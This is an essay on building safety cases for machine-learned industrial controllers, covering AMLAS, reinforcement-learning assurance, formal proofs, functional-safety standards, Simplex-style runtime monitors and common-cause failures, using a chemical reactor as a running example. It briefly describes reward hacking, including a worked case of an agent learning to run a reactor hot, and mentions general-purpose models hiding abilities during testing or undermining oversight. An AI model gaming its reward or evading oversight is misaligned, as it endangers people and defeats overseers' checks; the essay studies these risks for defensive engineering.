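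Making the requirement measurable is harder. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to look for wildfires. To limit the risk that firefighters miss a fire, the system must detect 95% of the active fires it images, locate each one to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. To limit wasted journeys, it must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

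An engineer can test these requirements, but the 95% is an average. A network that missed every fire in one kind of forest could still meet the 95% requirement if few fires started there. A team can avoid this by applying the requirement separately to each important condition. For the reactor, the team might require the controller to keep the temperature below the trip point in every upset on an agreed list, and never to cut the cooling while the temperature is high and rising. AMLAS always requires robustness as well, so the controller should meet both requirements even when a temperature reading is noisy or slightly wrong.

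The data then have to be relevant to the intended use, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. If the reactor's team divided just five quantities, such as feed concentration and cooling-water temperature, into ten bands each, it would have 100,000 combinations. A team isn't expected to have data for all of them, but it should know which ones are missing and explain why that is acceptable. Even a large data set can be unbalanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

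A separate team should gather the verification data, aiming to make the model fail, and should hide the data from the developers. Developers who see a failed case can train the model to handle that case without fixing the general weakness. For example, when the reactor's learned controller failed a test with a partly blocked cooling line, the supplier retrained it on blocked lines and it passed the same test. Because the supplier already knew about the test, the pass is weaker evidence than a pass on an unseen test would be. The assessor should ask for new tests, with blockages of different sizes that develop at different speeds.

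At the model-learning stage, developers usually train many candidate models and choose the one that scores best on their internal tests. That score probably overstates the model's performance somewhat, because it reflects luck as well as quality. This is another reason to test the chosen model again on data not used to choose it.

Habli and colleagues describe a case in which this stage found a hazard. A model had learned from hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose can be dangerous. The model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas clinicians had made one in only 3%. The developers gave the model information about how the dose was changing, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. The hazard analysis clearly improved the model, but the developers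 had penalised the same quantity they then measured, so some reduction was almost certain, and the comparison doesn't show that patients would recover more often.

A controller that did well at the earlier stages can still fail in deployment. For example, one tested with instant readings may behave differently when the plant's network delays them by several seconds. AMLAS suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs on live data while the old one stays in charge. On the reactor, this would be a good way to find unexpected sensor noise or slow responses. It would show much less about how well the learned controller controls the temperature, because its commands would have no effect and engineers could not see what happened if it commanded too little cooling.

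AMLAS sets out what a team has to justify but doesn't give criteria for passing. Its claims repeatedly use "sufficient", and the team and assessor have to decide what that means. It also leaves some of the most difficult claims undeveloped, including that the test platform represents the real one and that a formal model represents the trained network. A team could therefore complete every AMLAS document and still have no good estimate of how often its controller will cause a demand.

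### What changes with reinforcement learning

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Many learned controllers instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. The agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so its training data don't exist until training starts, and they depend on the reward.

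*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six stages into AMLAS-RL. Scoping stays the same, but the safety requirements have to cover sequences of actions, because a single action may be harmless or dangerous depending on what follows. The team also marks the requirements that conflict with the agent's main goal, so that developers know where they will face a trade-off.

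The data stage changes most. Instead of three data sets, the team produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties apply largely to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the whole operating domain and give the agent the same kind of inputs as the real sensors. To meet the balance property, the training plan has to make the agent explore widely enough and return to important situations.

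At the model-learning stage, the development log must record the reward, because an agent can score well in ways its designers did not want, a problem called reward hacking. Verification should therefore use measures other than the reward. After deployment, the log of erroneous behaviour must record whole sequences of events, because the mistake may have come long before the failure.

This scheme is circular because the team plans its data at stage 3 but designs the reward at stage 4, and the reward affects which data the agent collects. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and leave it to future work. A team would therefore have to recheck the coverage of the training data after training, using a record of the states the agent visited.

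### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The requirements were to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, to hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions, and to spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo.

The developers trained the agent with the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle in random positions, then ran 1,000 internal tests. A separate verification plan specified 500 more random trials, 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle, and a check on a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

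| Test | Missions that reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Missions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 in any mission | No more than 10% |
| Internal tests | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Random verification trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Simplified model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

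The vehicle appeared to pass until the verification team started it near the obstacle, where it missed two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise their plans. This shows why somebody other than the developers should look for difficult starting points. Random trials would have included few of them, and the overall averages would have hidden the weakness.

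The passing results are not conclusive. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate from about 57% to 63%, so the internal tests didn't establish that the vehicle met the 60% requirement. Likewise, a result of 57.6% in 250 trials doesn't prove that it failed. The limit of 20 time steps applies to each mission, but the results are averages, and an average of 15.9 could include many missions well over 20.

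The simplified model adds little independent support. It describes the vehicle by its remaining energy, its distance from the obstacle and unsafe zones, and whether it has crashed or arrived. The team estimated the chance of moving from one state to another by running 5,000 more trials of the same agent in the same simulator. One would therefore expect the model to agree closely with the other trials, and an error in the simulator would affect both.

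The formulas printed in the paper also appear to contain mistakes. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so as written it would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. One of the properties for the mathematical check uses the code for a collision instead of the code for reaching the goal. The agent's results suggest that the software was correct, but in a real safety case, an assessor relying on the documents would still have to ask which version the team had used.

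The example stops before deployment, and the team did not retrain the vehicle to see whether that would fix the problem. Imrie and colleagues also assume the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, which would test that assumption. So far the example shows that AMLAS-RL can expose a weakness in a small simulated task, but it does not show that the method leads to a safe controller.

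### A bad reward, an incomplete simulator and a missing start-up

The reactor's owner wants a high yield, and a slightly hotter reactor produces more. Suppose the supplier's reward gives the agent points for yield and takes away 10,000 points each time the shutdown acts. Running hot earns an extra 2 points an hour, or 17,520 a year, but raises the number of demands on the shutdown from 0.05 to 0.5 per year. The agent loses only 4,500 points a year for the extra 0.45 demands, so it will learn to run hot and will cause five times as many demands as the safety case allows.

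The penalty would have to be about 39,000 points before running hot no longer increased the agent's total reward. Even then, the agent can only learn from penalties it receives, and at 0.5 demands per year it would encounter about five in ten simulated years. The supplier could add smaller penalties for coming close to the trip temperature, which happens more often. Imrie and colleagues mention another approach, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate count of violations below a limit. The supplier could then put the limit on demands directly into training instead of guessing how many kilograms of product a demand is worth. The agent would still need enough experience of dangerous situations to learn to stay below the limit.

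An inaccurate simulator can cause a problem that no choice of reward would prevent. Suppose the reaction depends on a catalyst, a substance that speeds it up, and the catalyst in the simulator stays fresh. In the real plant, the catalyst gradually loses strength, so the reaction slows and gives off less heat. If the controller keeps supplying the cooling it learned for a fresh catalyst, the reactor will become too cold and unreacted feed will build up, which is the overcooling hazard from the earlier hazard analysis.

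Running more tests in the same simulator would not reveal this, and neither would handing the simulator to an independent verification team. Somebody has to compare the simulator's predictions with plant records covering a catalyst's whole life. But those records come from a reactor run by the old controller. If the learned controller runs the plant hotter or changes the cooling faster, it may take the reactor into conditions for which nobody has checked the simulator.

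The reactor's argument included an undeveloped side claim about the simulator. The team can now fill it in:

- Side claim: The simulated reactor behaves enough like the real one for the test results to apply.
  - Claim 3c: The simulator includes every effect that noticeably changes how fast the reactor produces or loses heat.
    - Evidence: A review by chemists and plant staff, covering catalyst ageing and deposits in the cooling jacket.
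  - Claim 3d: The simulator's predictions match the plant's behaviour throughout the life of a catalyst.
    - Evidence: A comparison with plant records that the supplier did not use to build the simulator.
  - Claim 3e: The learned controller keeps the reactor within the conditions that those records cover.
    - Evidence: A log of the states the reactor reached in the simulated tests.

Claim 3c is the weakest because it depends on people thinking of every relevant effect. Claim 3d gives some protection if they miss one, because the predictions should then eventually diverge from the records.

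The third problem is that training runs may start from too narrow a range of conditions. If every run starts with the reactor already at its working temperature, the agent never learns to bring a cold vessel full of feed up to temperature. Like the vehicle near the obstacle, it may do well on average but badly from that starting point. An agent also gets less practice at recovering from danger as it gets better at avoiding it, so the supplier should start some runs in the middle of an upset.

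The supplier could add start-ups to the training, or the operator could keep the old controller for start-up and exclude start-up from the claim. The second choice is probably easier to defend, but it creates a handover. The learned controller has to handle whatever temperature and feed level the old one leaves, so the training and tests need to include a realistic range of handovers.

### What a formal proof can establish about a neural network

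A test checks one input at a time, whereas a formal proof can cover every input in a range. For the reactor, a useful property to prove would be that the controller never reduces the cooling when the temperature is above its set point. A verification tool tries to prove that this holds for every combination of readings in the listed ranges, or to find a combination for which it fails. If it finds one, the developers can add similar cases to the training data.

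A very small network shows how the calculation works. Its input, x, is the rise above the set point, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of its two internal units outputs x, and the other outputs x − 0.5 or zero, whichever is larger. The network's output, the extra cooling, is the first unit's output minus the second's.

The quickest method works out a range for each unit separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1. This doesn't prove the property, because the lower limit is negative. But that limit comes from an impossible combination, with the first unit at its minimum and the second at its maximum.

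The tool can do better by treating the two states of the second unit separately. When x is below 0.5, the second unit outputs zero and the extra cooling equals x, which is not negative. When x is 0.5 or more, the extra cooling is x − (x − 0.5), which equals 0.5. The controller therefore never reduces the cooling in this range, which completes the proof.

Each unit that can switch between two states may double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Practical tools use tighter ranges to rule out most of them. Proof time therefore depends on the property and the range of inputs as well as the size of the network.

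A well-known early application was ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its neural-network version used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 internal units. Hawkins and colleagues report that researchers used automated solvers to check that its regions of advice were uniform and contained no inconsistent alerts. Another tool, DeepSafe, identified input regions where an unmanned aircraft system's network would always advise a weak left turn. Tools can now handle much larger networks, but these early results are still a good guide to the kind of property to check in a controller.

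A proof is easier to interpret for a controller than for an image classifier. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee that holds for one image, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06, is little help in predicting how the network will perform in rain. Habli and colleagues describe a method that instead measures how much haze, blur or loss of contrast a network can tolerate. When its developers applied it to six image classifiers, they found that which one was most accurate depended on how thick the haze was, so a team that ranked them on clear images could have chosen the wrong one. The reactor's controller has fewer inputs, and most have a physical meaning, so a plant engineer can use a proof that it responds safely when the temperature reading is off by up to two degrees.

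The proof still covers only the network's response to its inputs. The claim about demands concerns what the reactor does over minutes or hours, as each command changes the temperature and the new temperature leads to another command. Proving anything about that loop requires a mathematical model of the plant. Small uncertainties in the model can grow at each step until the range of possible temperatures is too wide to be useful. A model that omits catalyst ageing would undermine the proof, as it does simulated tests.

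Formal proof is most sensibly used here to rule out particular bad commands, such as cutting the cooling while the reactor is hot. This would be strong evidence that the controller won't take some of the unsafe control actions identified in the STPA. The team would still need tests and operating experience to estimate the number of demands per year.

### Usage levels and technology classes in the standards

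Functional safety standards were developed for software that people specify and write. ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that mature standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly prohibited it. Its technical report TR 5469 gives a way to judge how much this matters in a given case. It combines a usage level, based on what the AI does in relation to a safety function, with a technology class, based on whether engineers have suitable methods to assure the technology.

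| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It is part of the safety-related system and can make decisions for the safety function automatically | A network decides when to stop the feed |
| A2 | It is part of the safety-related system but cannot make those decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the shutdown's sensor |
| B1 | Engineers use it only to develop the safety-related system, and the resulting function can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes part of the shutdown logic |
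| B2 | Engineers use it only in development, and the resulting function cannot make automatic decisions | An AI tool helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller changes how often the shutdown must act |
| D | It is outside the safety function and separation prevents it from having any effect | A model on an isolated computer forecasts sales |

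Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but a team can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to achieve them. For class III, nobody has identified a satisfactory set of properties and methods. A model could move from class III to class II as methods improve. A simple model based on well-understood physics might be in class I, but a large neural network is unlikely to be, because its developers cannot trace its behaviour to a specification.

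The reactor's controller is at level C as long as the operator does not rely on it as a safety function. This is another advantage of accepting the figure of 0.1 demands per year. If the operator claimed a much lower rate, the learned controller would become safety-related, and the team would have to decide its class and find a standard that covered it.

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes to define its scope. In IEC's 2025 voting draft of Part 1, the standard applies by itself to class I software and together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, to class II software. The draft mentions class III only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs such software. Class III software itself therefore appears to fall outside the standard.

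The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. The scope on BSI's website lists classes I, II and III together in a garbled sentence, without making the same distinction. According to the foreword of IEC's draft, all of Part 3's requirements on AI are limited to references to outside guidance. An assessor who read only Part 3 could reach a different conclusion about class III from one who read Part 1.

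Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, lists Part 1 as still in development, with voting closed on 13 November 2026. The summary of the voted text shows that the scope deals with AI by technology class, but omits how it treats classes II and III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. Until then, a supplier would be unwise to promise that a class II safety function will comply, particularly because the detailed requirements are in TS 22440 rather than IEC 61508.

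IEC's draft of Part 1 also mentions safety cases. According to a note in it, a team can use one to show that it has met all the standard's relevant requirements. That would be a conformance argument, separate from the argument that the plant is safe.

### The BIG argument and general-purpose models

AMLAS covers only the learned component. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places it in a larger safety case. That case is meant to consider safety alongside other values such as privacy and fairness, connect the ethical, social and technical reasoning, and build on established safety practice.

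The top level of the argument is ethical and covers who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and whether that distribution is fair. This matters at the reactor, where the owner gains from a higher yield while workers and neighbours face most of the danger. The next level covers the whole system, including its hazards, backup equipment and human operators. The lowest level covers the model, and its form depends on whether developers trained the model for a specific purpose or for general use. AMLAS applies to models trained for a specific purpose.

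Habli and colleagues make a reasonable case that these arguments belong together. For example, a yield target that increases demands on the shutdown raises questions about the reward, the plant and the acceptable distribution of risk all at once. But their proposal is still mostly a template. They illustrate its parts with separate systems, such as the wildfire satellite and the sepsis model, and do not take any one system through the whole argument. They call for case studies on real systems.

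General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are the hardest to fit into a safety case. A safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment, but developers usually release these models for many uses at once. Developers have therefore tended to argue about capabilities instead. In Habli and colleagues' adaptation of an earlier proposal, the top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model is unable to cause such an outcome or that some control reduces the risk. That control might be an external safeguard, the model's own trustworthy behaviour, or oversight by another AI system whose judgement people have reason to trust.

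The main objection is that a capability doesn't cause harm by itself. Whether a model that can provide detailed information about pathogens is dangerous depends on who can use it, what materials they can get and what other safeguards exist. Habli and colleagues argue that discussions of capabilities often fail to separate the model from the society around it, and that existing work concentrates on catastrophic misuse and gives little attention to the more immediate risks of putting these models into products. They also note that arguments of this kind are at an early stage and have not yet been independently scrutinised.

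This objection is weaker for behaviour that would be a problem in almost any use, such as hiding abilities during testing or undermining oversight. Habli and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities to common-cause failures for this reason, and accept that developers should look for them before anyone has chosen a use. Evidence that a model lacks them would help every later safety case but could not replace one, because the model could still give a nurse the wrong dose.

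If the reactor's supplier built its controller on a general-purpose model, the operator could still state the operating domain, since the limits on feed and cooling water would be the same, but would struggle to support the claims beneath it. The original developer would have chosen the training data for other purposes and might not disclose the data, so nobody at the plant could argue that they were relevant or complete. If the model also accepted written instructions, the team would have no obvious way to divide all possible instructions into bands and look for empty cells. The operator would have to rely mainly on tests of the finished controller, and on protection that works even when the controller gives the wrong command.

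## Placing an independent safety function around the controller

When nobody can fully verify a controller, engineers usually put a simpler, separate safety function around it and base most of the safety claim on that function. The reactor's automatic shutdown only has to compare a temperature with a limit and close a valve, so a team can specify, build and test it by conventional methods. The operator then has to show that the learned controller goes wrong rarely enough and that the shutdown works when it does, which is much easier than showing that the controller is right in every situation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach for learned systems that are too complicated to verify completely.

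The table compares three common forms.

| Form | What it measures | When it acts | Time it needs | State it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process shutdown | A quantity such as temperature, pressure or gas concentration | When the measurement passes a fixed trip point | Delays in the sensor, logic and valve, plus the time the process takes to respond | The process has stopped |
| Simplex | The state of the plant and the controller's next command | Before the command takes the plant somewhere the backup could not recover from | One interval between checks, plus the backup's recovery time | The process is still running, under a backup controller |
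| Runtime assurance (ASTM F3269) | The function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both | When either passes a threshold set inside the safe limits | Everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | The aircraft is still flying, under a recovery function or the original one |

### Stopping the process

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a typical shutdown for a ship taking on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks and its concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% in air, the shutdown closes the valves between ship and shore, stops the pumps and closes the tank's filling valves. The response is the same whatever caused the leak.

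A shutdown has to act early enough for the process to respond. Suppose a cooling failure makes the reactor's temperature climb by 6 degrees a minute. The sensor takes 20 seconds to register the change, the logic takes 1 second, and the feed valve takes 9 seconds to close, so the temperature rises 3 degrees before the feed stops. The feed already in the vessel keeps reacting and adds another 12 degrees. The trip point therefore has to be at least 15 degrees below the temperature at which nothing can stop the runaway, plus an allowance for sensor error.

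Afterwards the reactor is still hot and needs cooling, but no new feed is entering and the staff have time to think. The main drawback is lost production, which gives operators a reason to look for a gentler response.

### Switching to a backup controller

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name "Simplex" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. In a Simplex arrangement, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the plant. A decision module checks its commands and, when necessary, switches to a simpler, verified backup controller. On the reactor, the old temperature controller would be the obvious backup.

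The difficulty is deciding when to switch, because a system can be within all its limits and already be impossible to save. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. If the brakes slow the car at a rate a, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Its state is recoverable only if its distance from the wall, d, is at least that large:

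> d ≥ v² ÷ 2a

The decision module predicts the car's state one step ahead. If the learned controller's command leads to a recoverable state, the module lets it through; otherwise, it applies full braking. A car that starts in a recoverable state will always stay in one, because each command either leads to another recoverable state or is full braking, which keeps the car in a recoverable state. This proof makes no assumptions about the learned controller.

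It does depend on assumptions about the car. If a wet road makes the brakes a fifth weaker, the car needs 25% more distance to stop, and a switch at the last moment that would be safe on a dry road comes too late. Similarly, the reactor's recoverable states depend on how much heat the cooling jacket can remove. As deposits build up in the jacket, the old controller may be unable by June to recover from a temperature it could have handled in January.

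Designers therefore switch early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that bases the margin on how fast the system's state can change and the time between checks. If the reactor can heat up by at most 6 degrees a minute and the module checks the temperature every 10 seconds, the margin has to be at least 1 degree.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states of a simple system in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that for a complicated system, it is often easier to simulate the backup controller at every check and see whether it brings the system to a known safe condition. Long simulations are less reliable because small errors grow. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with such checks, even the backup need not be verified beforehand. In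 its case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety argument then depends on the checking software and its model of the aircraft.

Someone also has to decide whether the learned controller gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional Simplex architecture the backup stays in charge for good. Automatic return keeps the better controller in use for longer, but the plant may keep switching between controllers. For the reactor, it would be sensible to keep the old controller in charge until an engineer finds out what went wrong.

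### Runtime assurance in aviation

The standards organisation ASTM sets out a general framework for this approach, mainly for unmanned aircraft, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The unverified function can be a learned autopilot, a commercial component with no safety records, or even a human pilot. A safety monitor watches it and can select one of several recovery functions.

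F3269 uses two sets of limits. The monitor acts when the aircraft or the function passes an inner threshold, and the protection has failed if the aircraft passes the outer limits. The gap between the two sets must leave enough time to detect the problem, choose and start a recovery function, switch to it and complete the recovery.

The standard also requires the designer to identify the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work, because the protection applies only there. If the monitor can detect trouble at any speed but the recovery manoeuvre works only above 150 knots, an aircraft at 140 knots is unprotected. The designer must then add another recovery function or prohibit use of the unverified function at that speed.

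One of the standard's examples is a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. The F-16's version, Auto GCAS, continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the system started a recovery now. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

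### Why the controller still matters

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) overstates the benefit of this approach when it says the architecture ensures that surprises in a learned component do not affect safety. That would be true only if the protection never failed. The reactor's shutdown sometimes fails, and each demand is another chance for it to fail.

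If the learned controller causes 1 demand per year instead of 0.1, the simple formula gives a runaway frequency of 1 × 0.01 × 0.0044, or about 44 in a million per year. This is nine times the target, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before.

To meet the target again, the operator would need a shutdown with a PFD of at most 0.0005, which is in the range for SIL 3. Testing the existing channel every six weeks instead of every year would lower the calculated PFD enough. But each test may temporarily disable the shutdown and gives a technician another chance to leave a valve in the wrong position. A single channel is also unlikely to satisfy the standard's fault-tolerance requirements for SIL 3. The operator would probably do better to improve the controller.

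A bad controller can also place more severe demands on the safety function. Suppose it closes the cooling valve so abruptly that the temperature climbs by 20 degrees a minute instead of 6. The reactor then heats up by 10 degrees instead of 3 before the feed stops. The shutdown may act too late even if it works as designed. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for designing the unverified function well.

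### What the operator has to show about the shutdown

The shutdown has to detect the hazard in time, and a high-temperature trip detects overcooling too late. By the time the accumulated feed starts to react and raises the temperature to the trip point, the vessel may contain too much feed for stopping the supply to help. The operator needs another trip, perhaps one that stops the feed when the reactor is too cold to consume it.

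A monitor can also watch for conditions the controller was not designed for. The argument templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include separate guards for the environment, the learned component's health and its behaviour. On the reactor, an environmental guard could switch to the old controller whenever the feed or cooling water left its listed limits. The plant would then enforce the operating domain stated in the safety case.

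Evidence that the shutdown acts in time should come from the plant itself. A valve that closed in 9 seconds when new may take 20 after several years, so the yearly test should record whether the valve closes and how long it takes.

The shutdown also needs to be able to override the learned controller. If they share a feed valve, a faulty controller might reopen it, so the shutdown should have its own valve on the same line. It should also keep the cooling water flowing, in case the controller cuts the water when the feed stops. In Auto GCAS, the pilot has final authority and can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. This makes sense because the pilot may have information the system lacks. Giving a learned controller the same authority would be hard to justify, because its mistakes are the reason for having a shutdown.

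Finally, the shutdown must not trip so often that the staff disable it. Auto GCAS had three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because the system cannot prevent them while it is switched off. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

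Even a short bypass can make the reactor miss its safety target. If the staff disable the shutdown for two days a year while the plant keeps running, it is unavailable 0.55% of the time, which alone exceeds the permitted PFD of 0.005 (0.5%). Together with hardware failures, the bypass raises the frequency of a runaway to about 10 in a million per year, twice the target. The operator should therefore set a limit on false trips and log every bypass.

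### How separate protections fail together

The reactor calculation depends on the three protections failing independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent protections. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or power.

A backup can lose most of its benefit if even a small share of failures disable both channels. Suppose the operator adds a second, identical shutdown channel to reach the target PFD of 0.0005, and either channel can stop the feed by itself. If the channels failed independently, the average chance that both had failed would be about 0.000026. But if 5% of failures disabled both channels, those failures would add 0.05 × 0.0044, or about 0.00022, which is around 90% of the total. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. If it were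 more than about 11%, the pair would miss the target.

Separately written versions of a program can share faults too, as the experiment with 27 versions showed. Knight and Leveson (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986) had students at two American universities write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of a million tests.

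The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed. One program written in Virginia failed 323 tests, and one written in California failed all of those tests too.

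About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Neither mistake came from the specification, and using programmers from different universities did not prevent them.

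Extra versions still helped considerably. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a version failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. If versions had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together only about 0.4 times. Multiplying the failure rates would therefore have underestimated joint failures by a factor of more than 30.

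Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the student with the most real-time experience also made several of the shared mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused supporters of multi-version programming of making inaccurate statements about the experiment. It is still good evidence that independence needs to be shown rather than assumed.

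The issue matters in practice again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. Versions from one language model may well be less independent than those from 27 students, since they all come from the same training.

Learned controllers have a similar problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundancy is still vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It favours using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Suppose the reactor's supplier trained a second network to monitor the first, using the same simulator, in which the catalyst never ages. Neither network would have learned about catalyst ageing, so they could agree and both be wrong.

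The shutdown is better protected from such errors because it does a different and much simpler job. The relief valve is better protected still, since it is spring-loaded and opens in response to pressure, without software or a temperature reading. But the two can still share assumptions even though they use different technology. If the designers of both underestimated how fast the reaction can produce heat, the shutdown may trip too late and the relief valve may be too small.

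### Learned controllers in industry

The evidence for the best-known learned controller in a chemical plant comes from company statements. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese supplier of control systems, and the chemical company ENEOS Materials announced that an ENEOS Materials plant would formally adopt a reinforcement-learning controller for a distillation column after a trial of almost a year. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says the controller operates two valves and remains in routine use. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa's AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant* also reports the adoption and mentions a 35-day run.

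This shows that a learned controller can run part of a real plant for a long time, but it is much weaker evidence of a low demand rate. Even if the controller had caused no demands in a full year, the 3/t rule would only show, at 95% confidence, that its demand rate was below 3 per year, while the reactor's operator needs a limit of 0.1 per year. A safety case for such a column would also have to identify the shutdowns and relief valves behind the controller and report how often they had acted.

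Such controllers may soon be common. Yokogawa began selling a new version of its CENTUM control system, with AI functions as standard, on 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, says that the learned controller runs in the field control station, the computer that runs the plant's ordinary control loops. On the reactor, the shutdown logic would then have to run on separate hardware, because otherwise one fault in the station could both make a shutdown necessary and prevent it.

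Flehmig and colleagues set out the protective layers more explicitly in their hydrogen design. One set of models estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking, and another forecasts where the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. Operators can use these predictions to act before the gas reaches the flammability limit and triggers an expensive shutdown. The emergency shutdown uses conventional logic and works regardless of what the AI predicts. Flehmig and colleagues therefore assign the AI to level D in ISO/IEC's scheme, the level for AI that cannot affect the safety function.

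The AI and the shutdown are not fully separate, because they can use the same sensors. If a sensor reads too low, the forecast may reassure the operators just when the shutdown fails to trip. The forecast is also meant to change how often the shutdown has to act, which seems closer to level C, indirect influence. The design is still sensible, but it has not yet been deployed. Flehmig and colleagues tested the models on published data from hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, not on a ship.

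### When there is no quick safe state

The method works well for the reactor because stopping the feed usually leads quickly to a safe state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that no response is safe for every machine. A robot that stops abruptly may fall over or drop a load, and a car that stops may be in the path of traffic.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a backup controller could fly it in a circle. This gives people time to deal with the problem, but the circle is safe only while the aircraft has fuel, working engines and clear airspace, and a person or an automated system still has to land it.

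This changes what the safety case has to prove. The reactor's shutdown needs to work for less than a minute, so a PFD is a suitable measure of its reliability. A recovery function that takes over in the middle of a flight may have to work for hours, so its failure rate while running matters too. If it also has to land the aircraft in bad weather, it may be almost as complicated as the function it replaces. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the protective components need the same level of assurance that the function they protect would otherwise have needed. This is worthwhile only when they are much simpler than that function.

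Some recovery functions also can't work in every part of a flight. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow. A sudden pull-up could cause an accident in those conditions, but the restrictions leave the pilot without this protection.

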